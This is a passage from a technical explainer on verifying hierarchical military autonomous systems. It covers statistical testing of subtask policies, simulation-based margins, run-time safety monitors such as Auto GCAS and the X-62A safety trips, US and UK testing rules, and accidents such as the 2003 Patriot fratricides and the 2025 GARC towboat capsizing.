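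These results show that the method can plan around a weak policy and reuse good ones. They do not give a strict guarantee, because the researchers estimated each success rate from trials with random entry conditions, using 300 trials per estimate in the grid version. A policy that succeeds in 297 of 300 trials has an observed rate of 99%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as low as 97.4%. At that lower rate, five policies in a row would all succeed only 88% of the time.

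The labyrinths also contained only one agent and no opponent. Neary and colleagues leave extensions to several agents and to more than two levels for future work. In principle, the proof would hold against an enemy if each *p* remained a lower bound whatever the enemy did, but ordinary trials cannot establish such a bound.

### How many trials does this take?

The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from the labyrinth experiments. Suppose a mission has five subtasks in a row, the navy wants 95% confidence that the mission succeeds at least 95% of the time, and it allows no failures in testing.

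| What the navy wants to show | Successful trials needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| This mission meets its target, from trials of the whole mission | 59 missions | 59 |
| This mission meets its target, from trials of the subtasks | 59 of each subtask | 295 |
| Every subtask meets its own target of 98.98% | 449 of each subtask | 2,245 |

The first row follows because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. For the second, if the five subtasks have success rates *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of no failures in 59 trials of each is (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅)⁵⁹, which is also below 5% when the product of the rates is less than 0.95. This works only if the trials are independent and each subtask starts as it would in the mission.

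For the last row, the navy needs 99% confidence in each subtask, so that the chance of being wrong about any of the five is at most 5%. The smallest number of trials that brings 0.9898ⁿ below 1% is 449.

For a force with only one mission, testing the whole mission requires the least testing. However, the navy can reuse the results of the larger test. Once all five subtasks meet their own targets, any mission made of up to five of them meets the 95% target, provided that they fit together. The results in the second row are much less useful for this, because 59 successes show only that a subtask works about 95% of the time, and a mission that repeats it five times might succeed only 77% of the time.

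If all the subtasks are equally long, running 2,245 of them takes as long as running 449 missions. Testing each mission separately takes as long as running 59 missions, so the larger test saves time when there are at least eight missions to test.

Allowing no failures is also very strict. If each subtask's true success rate is 99.5%, the mission succeeds 97.5% of the time, which is good enough to pass. But the chance of no failures in 2,245 trials is only about one in 77,000. A navy would have to allow some failures and run more trials to compensate.

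More random trials would not solve the problem of the worst entry condition. Suppose a policy always fails from one in a thousand of its entry conditions and always succeeds from the rest. It has a 64% chance of passing all 449 trials, yet its *p* in Theorem 1 is zero. If the subtask before it always ends in one of the failing conditions, whether by chance or because an enemy arranges it, the mission always fails. Engineers therefore need to search for difficult entry conditions, or prove that the policy can handle every entry condition.

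### Plans that the levels below can carry out

The upper level of a planning hierarchy works with a simplified version of the problem, so its plan may be impossible to carry out. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, every plan that solves the simplified problem can be expanded into a detailed plan that works. The lower levels can then fill in the steps without ever sending the plan back.

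The patrol does not have this property if the planner considers only the size of each area. It might give a group a long, thin strip 40 km from end to end, in which no assignment of tasks can satisfy the ten-minute rule. The planner would rate this strip the same as a compact area of equal size in which the boats could reach every contact in time. The navy could restore the property by letting the planner choose only areas in which three boats can always satisfy the rule. This excludes some plans that would have worked, but the group controller never receives an area that its boats cannot cover in time.

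The property guarantees only that a detailed plan exists. The group controller still has to find it in time, and the boats have to carry it out. When the property does not hold, a lower level needs a way to report that it cannot perform its part. The labyrinth algorithm provides this during training by choosing another route when a policy's success rate is low.

In *Towards a Hierarchical-Control Architecture for Distributed Autonomous Systems*, Calinescu and Yonbawi (2018) propose dividing a team's work among its robots during the mission. In their search-and-rescue design, each robot calculates which areas it could search and how much energy this would take. The robots exchange summaries, and the upper control loop divides the search so that every area has at least one robot. A lower control loop in each robot then plans that robot's work. Both loops use formal models small enough to check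 during the mission.

The upper loop makes cautious assumptions, such as that a robot will use more energy than normal. This gives the lower loop some slack, and it can handle any problem within that slack without involving the rest of the team. If the lower loop can no longer make a workable plan, it reports this and the team divides the work again.

Calinescu and Yonbawi compare allowances of 10% and 20% for extra energy. If energy use is proportional to area, a robot with a 10% allowance can accept 91% of the area it could normally search, and one with a 20% allowance can accept 83%. The larger allowance reduces efficiency somewhat but leads to fewer interruptions. The design is promising but unproven. The researchers built a laboratory prototype with three small robots but did not publish measurements of its performance.

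### A limit on the gap between model and boat

Slack is easier to choose when engineers can prove how far a vehicle may depart from its simplified model. Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations*, describe a way to do this. Engineers design a controller for a simple model and then use a formula to convert its commands into commands for the real system. A simulation function *V* shows that the two stay close together. It has these properties:

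- *V* is never smaller than the distance between the simple model and the real system.
- When the engineers use the conversion formula, *V* shrinks whenever it is above some limit *ε*.

If *V* starts below *ε*, it therefore stays there, and so does the distance.

Suppose the planner treats a boat as a point *z* that moves with any velocity *w*, so *z*′ = *w*. The real boat, at position *x*, steers with velocity *u* but also drifts in a current *d* of up to 1 m/s, so *x*′ = *u* + *d*. The conversion formula is

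*u* = *w* − 0.05(*x* − *z*).

It gives the boat the planned velocity plus a correction towards the planned position. The gap *e* = *x* − *z* then changes according to

*e*′ = −0.05*e* + *d*.

When the gap exceeds 20 m, the correction is stronger than any current, so the gap shrinks. The simulation function is the length of *e*, and *ε* is 20 m. If the planner keeps the point at least 220 m from every neutral vessel, the boat stays at least 200 m away.

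This limit holds for the whole mission because the formula keeps correcting the error, whereas errors can build up in a reachability calculation. But the correction may need an extra 1 m/s, so the planner can use only 14.4 of the boat's 15.4 m/s, which covers about 8.7 km in ten minutes instead of 9.3 km. The example also assumes that the boat can change direction instantly, and a realistic model would need a larger margin.

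The calculation is harder with several boats because they affect one another. If boat 1 drifts off its planned course, boat 2 may have to move aside, and then boat 1 may have to react to boat 2. *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2015) gives a condition for combining the simple models of separate parts into one for the whole. It is a small-gain condition, which requires each disturbance to get weaker as it travels round the loop.

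For instance, suppose each boat's gap is at most 20 m plus half of the other's gap. If the larger gap is *g*, then *g* ≤ 20 + 0.5*g*, so neither gap can exceed 40 m. If each gap could instead be as large as 20 m plus all of the other's gap, the inequality would be *g* ≤ 20 + *g*, which sets no limit. The boats' guarantees are as circular as those of the waiting controller and boat, but the small-gain condition makes the reasoning sound.

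### Which difficulties do these methods remove?

Each method deals with some of the eight causes that make a system with several levels hard to verify, and only under certain conditions.

| Cause of difficulty | Methods that help | What engineers still need |
|---|---|---|
| States multiply | Contracts, the platooning theorem and the high-level model of Neary and colleagues | Parts that affect each other only in ways that the contracts or models include |
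| Simplified picture of the level below | Simulation functions, downward refinement and slack | Proof that the real vehicle stays within the margin |
| Situations that the tests did not include | Theorem 1 | A success rate that holds from every entry condition |
| Replacing one level | Contracts and reusable subsystems | Proof or tests that the new part meets the old contract |
| Different time scales and mathematics | The platooning theorem and simulation functions | Requirements that separate cleanly, or a formula that connects the models |
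| Every order obeyed, but the intent lost | Contracts, if someone has written the intent as a requirement for the whole | Validation of that requirement |
| Lost communications and changes of authority | The design by Calinescu and Yonbawi, for some changes within a team | A safe rule for vehicles that cannot exchange summaries |
| An adversary who looks for the worst case | Contracts proved for every permitted input | Assumptions that the enemy cannot break |

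If a replacement meets the old contract, the other levels need no new verification. The navy could buy a new group controller and keep its proof about the boats, as long as the new controller still sends its orders within a minute and to a boat within 5 km. If it needs three minutes, step 4 of the contract check fails, and the navy learns this before the boats leave harbour.

Lost intent is harder to deal with because the method depends on a written requirement. Once the navy has a rule that no more than three boats may be within 2 km of the harbour entrance, it can divide the limit, allowing two boats from group A and one from group B. If each group's controller obeys its own limit, the total can never exceed three, and neither controller needs information about the other group. But group B cannot send a second boat even when group A has none there. A more flexible rule would let the groups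 use each other's unused places, but the proof would then depend on messages between them.

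## What can run-time monitors catch, and at which level?

A contract for a boat is useful only if the boat's software meets it, and engineers often cannot prove that a learned steering policy does. They can instead use the Simplex arrangement, in which the unverified policy proposes actions, a simpler run-time monitor checks each one, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch between the two controllers.

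Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, find this arrangement attractive because the proof does not get harder as the unverified controller becomes more complex, and it stays valid when that controller changes. This suits an air force that wants to replace mission software in hours. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that some confidence in the unverified controller is still needed.

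### The switching rule

A boat can obey the distance rule now and still be certain to break it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the safe set *S*, the states from which the fallback controller can keep satisfying the rule indefinitely.

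*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the Simplex switching rule. In simpler notation, it is:

- *u* = *p* if *f*(*x*, *p*) ∈ *S*
- *u* = *b* otherwise

Here *x* is the current state, *p* is the proposed action, *b* is the fallback controller's action, and *u* is the action the boat performs. The function *f*(*x*, *p*) predicts the state one time step later. A boat that starts in *S* stays there, because the monitor accepts only actions that keep it in *S*, and the fallback controller can always keep it there.

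Suppose a boat is heading straight for an anchored trawler, and its fallback controller reverses the engines, which slows the boat by 0.5 m/s every second. The boat needs *v*²/(2 × 0.5) = *v*² metres to stop from speed *v*. The safe set therefore contains every state in which the boat is at least 200 + *v*² metres from the trawler.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Closest safe distance at that speed |
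|---|---|---|
| 10 knots (5.1 m/s) | 26 m | 226 m |
| 20 knots (10.3 m/s) | 106 m | 306 m |
| 30 knots (15.4 m/s) | 238 m | 438 m |

The boat is travelling at 30 knots, 460 m from the trawler, and the policy proposes to carry straight on. One second later the boat would be about 445 m away, so the monitor accepts. The policy then proposes the same action again, which would bring the boat to 429 m. The monitor rejects this, the fallback controller brakes from 445 m, and the boat stops about 206 m from the trawler.

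The "keep clear" behaviour in the earlier behaviour tree used a fixed threshold of 400 m. If the boat could only brake, this threshold would be too late at 30 knots, because the boat would stop 162 m from the trawler. At 10 knots, it would interrupt the boat's task 174 m sooner than necessary.

If the trawler is moving towards the boat at 5 m/s, stopping is not a safe fallback. The trawler covers 154 m in the 31 seconds the boat takes to stop, and then keeps coming. A fallback manoeuvre has to end in a condition that the vehicle can maintain. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a ground vehicle can often stop somewhere safe, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft might have to circle.

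A sudden switch can also make a vehicle alternate rapidly between controllers. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, as Sprague and Ögren suggest for behaviour trees, or with a filter that changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. Such filters often use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set, to limit how quickly the vehicle may approach the set's edge.

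### Fighters that avoid the ground

The best-documented run-time monitor in military service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the human pilot is the unverified controller. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path, with a safety margin, touches the ground profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

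In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

Auto GCAS puts doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Avoiding nuisance recoveries matters for safety as well as comfort. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system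 off.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that development testing included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of those in service, the navy's earlier method gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.18% of recoveries would fail. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

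Other counts differ, partly because officials disagree about which recoveries to credit to the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts only one. Even the lower counts are strong evidence that a monitor can work at the vehicle level, where the danger is well defined, the terrain does not move, and one simple manoeuvre nearly always helps.

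### Learned agents in a real fighter

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. Learned agents flew it in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the US Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights in total, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

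An older safety system made such frequent changes acceptable. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. If the aircraft nears one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The team left this system unchanged when it installed the learned agents. The school's chief test pilot said each test was therefore no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

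Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agents during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, which would leave a safety pilot very little time to intervene.

This is good evidence that a team can test learned agents safely in a crewed aircraft. But Kohler doesn't report the number of automatic trips, which would show how often the agents approached a limit. An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot, so its fallback controller would have to stabilise the aircraft, fly it home and land it.

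*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer kind of protection tested on the X-62A, a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, it passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. A person was flying, so these flights did not test the filter with a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) pairs a filter with a learned controller, but only in simulation, where the controller flies a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft.

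*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) recommends testing the monitor with a scripted controller as well as a learned one. This is sensible because a script can be written to steer towards a limit, whereas a good learned controller might never go near it.

In April 2026, an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. That month, the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School also tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The article does not report how well the rules worked.

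### Monitors inside behaviour trees

A monitor can also check decisions about the mission. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) extended BehaVerify so that a behaviour tree can react to an alarm. The engineer writes a requirement in linear temporal logic, and a tool converts it into an automaton. After each step, the monitor updates the set of states that the automaton could be in. If the set is empty, the system has broken the requirement. If the set contains a state that guarantees success, the system has met it. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

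The researchers tested two run-time monitors on a simulated drone that normally moves two squares at a time. One monitor raises an alarm if the next move would hit an obstacle, and the other if the drone is about to reverse direction. After either alarm, the drone moves only one square. The model checker nuXmv confirmed that the tree with its monitors never flies the drone into an obstacle. When they removed the obstacle monitor, nuXmv found a crash.

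The second monitor is there because the drone can otherwise jump back and forth forever without reaching its goal. No monitor can detect a breach of "the drone eventually reaches its goal", since the drone might still get there later, so the researchers monitored reversals as a warning sign. Proving that the drone always reached its goal was much harder, and they completed that proof for only one grid, nine squares by nine, in about 25 minutes. The navy's ten-minute rule is easier to monitor because it has a deadline.

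Timing also limits what a monitor can prevent. Copilot, a NASA tool, generated a reversal monitor that raised its alarm one step late. That delay would be acceptable for a fault log, but the alarm would come too late to prevent the move.

*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) uses a whole behaviour tree as the monitor for a self-driving Renault Mégane. It starts from a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can cause each hazard. The supervisor checks failures with a sequence node if they must occur together to cause a hazard, and with a fallback node if any one is enough. When it detects a hazard, it triggers an action such as emergency braking.

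The researchers introduced faults in 80 tests, 47 with a single fault and 33 with several. On average, the supervisor identified the correct fault 94% of the time, and it gave false alarms in 2% of normal conditions. An early version gave many more false alarms because it flagged the car as speeding whenever the planned speed dropped, before the car had time to slow down. Even a simple speed-limit rule therefore needs a tolerance and a time allowance.

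The supervisor can identify only one fault at a time, because it stops at the first one it finds. This is a serious weakness in a military vehicle. An enemy might jam its navigation just as its steering is damaged, and the right response to one fault could be wrong when both are present.

### From one vehicle to the mission

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether a vehicle-level monitor can detect faulty orders. In a driving simulation, they introduced commands that made a car miss a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its travel budget. The car could usually carry out these commands without hitting anything. Each arrangement had 108 runs.

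| Arrangement | Missions completed | Runs in which it detected the mission fault |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Vehicle-level Simplex monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor that checks whether the mission is breaking a rule now | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor that also predicts whether the car can still finish | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex monitor had no information about checkpoints or budgets, so it could not have detected these faults. The third arrangement had that information but often raised the alarm too late. The mission completion rate rose from 52% when the predicting monitor looked one step ahead to 72% when it looked four steps ahead.

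In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller had taken over but could not prevent the mission from failing. It kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. In 24 of the failures, the car also broke a vehicle-safety limit. The Simplex guarantee depends on the fallback controller working from every state in the safe set, which nobody had shown for the controller in this experiment.

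The same approach could protect the navy's ten-minute rule. In the boat's contract, the boat gained about 617 m per minute on a fleeing contact. At that rate, once a contact has waited *t* minutes, a free boat can still reach it in time only from within

617 × (10 − *t*) metres,

ignoring turns and traffic. This defines a safe set for the group. Suppose a contact has waited four minutes and the only free boat is 3.5 km away, just inside the limit of 3.7 km. The group controller proposes to send that boat on patrol in the opposite direction. A minute later the limit would be 3.1 km and the boat would be even further away, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback controller orders the boat to follow the contact. With several contacts waiting, the monitor would have to check that each can have a boat of its own.

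### Which rules of engagement can a program check?

*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (September 2026), by the British arms company BAE Systems, makes a much broader claim. It describes a "governance" layer that checks every proposed action before a vehicle carries it out. The layer compares the action with geofences (boundaries on a map), safety policies, human authorisation and rules of engagement (orders stating when military units may use force). It is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same answer.

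The layer is easier to test because it is deterministic, but its inputs can still be wrong. The article gives no test results, so the claim depends on whether engineers can write each rule as a condition a program can check.

| Rule | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside an area | The reported position is inside the boundary | Whether the boundary still suits the mission |
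| Attack only with approval | A valid approval names this target and has not expired | Whether the person who approved it understood the situation |
| Fire only in response to a hostile act | A sensor has reported a shot | Whether the shot was deliberate, and who fired it |
| Attack only military targets | A classifier's confidence is above a set figure | Whether the object really is a military target |
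| Cause no civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage | The estimated number of civilians nearby is below a fixed limit | How much harm this particular advantage could justify |

BAE Systems' claim is convincing for the first two rules. The last three contain words such as "hostile" and "excessive", and a program can check only a substitute for them. A fixed limit on civilians may be a useful extra safeguard, but it cannot replace the comparison the rule requires.

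BAE Systems' own example avoids much of this difficulty. A team of drones finds a target, plans a strike and then waits for a person to approve it. A program can enforce this because it only has to check that the approval exists. But circumstances can change after approval. A contact travelling at 10 knots covers about 3 km in ten minutes, and by then it could be alongside a ferry. An approval should therefore expire quickly and specify which changes cancel it.

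A layer that checks actions one at a time can also miss two kinds of violation. Several permitted actions may add up to a forbidden one, as they did when Kekatos and colleagues' four vehicles divided intelligence collection among them. And if the group controller ignores a contact, it proposes no action for the layer to reject, so the ten-minute rule needs a monitor with its own clock.

### When the sensors are wrong

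A faulty sensor can make a monitor miss a danger or cause harm itself. Hobbs and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, a failed navigation sensor could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own hardware and software, and does not intervene if it finds a fault in a part it relies on. This follows the "do no harm" rule but leaves the pilot without protection.

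Simple checks can find missing signals or impossible values, but they are less effective against an enemy who sends false signals. Suppose a boat rejects any satellite position that jumps by more than 50 m in a second. A false signal that drifts by 1 m per second passes this check, and after five minutes the boat is 300 m from the position its monitor is using. The monitor could then report that the boat is inside its area when it has already crossed the boundary.

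A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. One that checks every second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will interrupt an eight-hour patrol about three times. A crew might switch it off, as the pilot predicted for Auto GCAS. On an uncrewed boat, the navy would more likely loosen the limits until the interruptions stop.

### When two overrides conflict

The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners also developed an automatic system that prevents collisions between aircraft. A fighter may need to descend to avoid another aircraft, but it has to climb to avoid the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the developers have combined the air and ground collision avoidance systems into one.

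The same conflict can occur between levels. Suppose a group-level monitor keeps each boat inside its area, and a vehicle-level monitor keeps each boat away from neutral vessels. A boat is travelling north along the eastern edge of its area when a trawler approaches from the north-west. The vehicle-level fallback controller turns the boat east, away from the trawler, while the group-level one turns it west, away from the boundary. If control alternates between them, the boat may continue north and break both rules.

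Each proof can be correct, because each assumes that its own fallback controller has control. Engineers need to find a set of states, smaller than the overlap of the two safe sets, from which a single manoeuvre satisfies both rules. Otherwise they must decide which rule comes first and accept that the other is no longer guaranteed. For the patrol, the distance rule should probably come first, since crossing a boundary is usually less dangerous than a collision, unless the boundary marks a minefield or another country's waters.

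### When a safe boat leaves a gap

A fallback controller that protects one boat can make the group fail. Suppose one boat detected a contact six minutes ago, and a second boat is following the contact but does not yet have it within sensor range. A trawler crosses the second boat's path, and the fallback controller stops the boat at a safe distance. By then, only a free boat within about 2.5 km of the contact can take over in time. The interface must therefore include a report that the fallback controller has taken over, and the group-level monitor must treat the boat as unavailable from that moment.

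As with lost communications, one cause can affect several boats at once. If each boat in a group of three spends 10% of its time under fallback control, and these periods are independent, all three are unavailable 0.1% of the time. But if the cause is a fishing fleet that crosses the area and stops them all together, all three could be unavailable as much as 10% of the time. The group controller would then have no boat to send, however early its monitor raised the alarm. The navy could keep a reserve boat outside the area, but it would be further from every contact and might arrive too late.

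## How are layered systems tested before use, and where have they failed?

A navy that relies on contracts and run-time monitors must still convince someone in authority that they work. US and UK rules require verification or assurance of autonomous systems but let each programme choose many of the methods. Armed forces have had accidents with systems that divide decisions between people and several computer programs. In most of these accidents, at least part of the problem was what one part of the system received, or failed to receive, from another.

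### US rules

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it.

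The directive's central testing rule requires every system to go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, including a search for unexpected behaviour that complex surroundings might cause. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, reproduces the rule in an annotated copy of the directive.

If engineers change a system after its first operational tests, the directive also requires them to run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to confirm that the safety features still work. They must identify any new operating states and any new transitions between states. A change in the transitions may require retesting the whole system.

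This rule suits a state machine, whose states and transitions engineers can list. It suits a learned policy less well, because retraining can change the policy's behaviour without adding an operating state. The directive also treats the weapon system as a whole and gives no method for combining evidence about parts from different suppliers, such as the mission software and flight software of a drone wingman.

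The directive's exclusions include autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it would not apply to an unarmed patrol boat. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having a policy and a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks of autonomous weapons.

More detailed rules sit below the directive. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it. They cover two kinds of testing:

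- In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specification while they are still building it.
- In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions. This can also reveal that the specification is wrong, so it contributes to validation.

"Operational" here means "in realistic use" and has nothing to do with the operational level of command.

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* governs operational testing in the Department of Defense, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both took effect on 9 December 2024.

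The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. The September guidebook's policy review includes Directive 3000.09 and an instruction on verifying models and simulations. That instruction matters for layered systems because much of the evidence about their upper levels is likely to come from simulation.

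On its page about the September guidebook, the Department of War calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging.

The staffing and scope of testing also changed in 2025 and 2026. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a Pentagon office that is independent of the armed services and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The director had approved the manual on autonomous systems less than six months earlier, so the office had to apply new procedures with far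 fewer people. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department also issued a manual on cyber testing, which is relevant to any system that an enemy could send forged orders.

### British and European rules

The UK's main directive is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to the summary of V1.1 in AGORA, a database of AI policies, the ministry's AI must comply with the law and with five principles, including reliability. JSP 936 also gives guidance on safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. It covers a much wider range of software than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to the ministry's AI in general, not only to weapons.

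Assurance, the usual British term, is weaker than proof. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, describes it in an introductory booklet, *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, as confidence that bad outcomes are unlikely, not a guarantee against them. Dstl also warns that assessors who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. A navy should therefore be suspicious of a test report in which six boats never break a rule.

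In a notice to the organisations it regulates, the UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) explains that AI differs from ordinary software most in its low-level requirements and their verification. Engineers can write a requirement for each small piece of ordinary code and check that piece against it, but a neural network has no such pieces. The Authority says the resulting risks may be hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", which probably means protective design around the AI, such as a run-time monitor and a fallback controller.

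NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, and its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide approach to testing and verification. Both set policy aims but leave test requirements to the member states. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, from a group at the European Defence Agency, an EU body, is more detailed and includes a ten-step process for establishing that an AI-based system is trustworthy.

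### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A Patriot battery uses radar to track objects in the air, and its software classifies them. The battery takes orders from a battalion headquarters, which should also give it a wider picture of the airspace. The battery that hit the Tornado had the task of watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its rules of engagement also allowed it to defend itself. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry in 2004. They describe these events:

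1. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's radar picked it up.
2. The software compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
3. The battery sent an electronic identification signal and received no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. The object met all the criteria for a missile, so they fired in self-defence.

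The board found several causes. The criteria were too broad because they described anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those that Iraq might have. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board also noted that the battery's crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

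The classification error therefore occurred at the tactical level, and poor interfaces with the aircraft and the headquarters removed two chances to correct it. The evidence for the error is strong, but the transponder fault is only a reasonable inference.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review. The summary criticised the identification equipment, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

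The task force also pointed out the large number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That error rate would look excellent in a test report, but it would produce about four false missiles for every nine real ones. A crew that trusted every missile classification would be wrong almost a third of the time.

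### A boat under tow, June 2025

The US Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, is a 16-foot uncrewed boat built by BlackSea Technologies. On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test of autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The GARCs' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea.

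The most detailed account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). One GARC running L3Harris's software lurched forward in autonomy mode, which required it to stay 80 m from every other object. Still on its towline, it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the GARC. His boat capsized and threw him into the water.

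The GARC then turned back towards the capsized boat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his vessel in its way, and a third boat pulled the man out. The incident lasted about three minutes, and the man was not seriously injured.

According to Manson, safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* had already reported a similar preliminary finding from a Navy spokesperson, who said the boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on.

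The mistaken message is therefore well established, but what started autonomy mode afterward is not. Disabling a lock should only allow the mode to be started. Either the same message also started it, another command was already waiting, or something else switched it on. These faults would need different repairs.

The steering software may have been following its specification. If the towline was shorter than 80 m, the boat could not get 80 m from the towboat, however hard it pulled. The boat was also in a marina, which may have had few places 80 m from everything. In a learned hierarchy, autonomy mode would be called an option, and its start set should have excluded every state in which the boat was under tow or in harbour. Only the lock enforced that limit, and a single message from the dock removed the lock.

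Afterwards, the organisers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These changes are sensible because they work even if someone on the dock makes the same mistake. However, the button adds another state for engineers to test. If somebody forgets to release it, the boat may reach its test area and fail to start.

### One boat runs into another, July 2025

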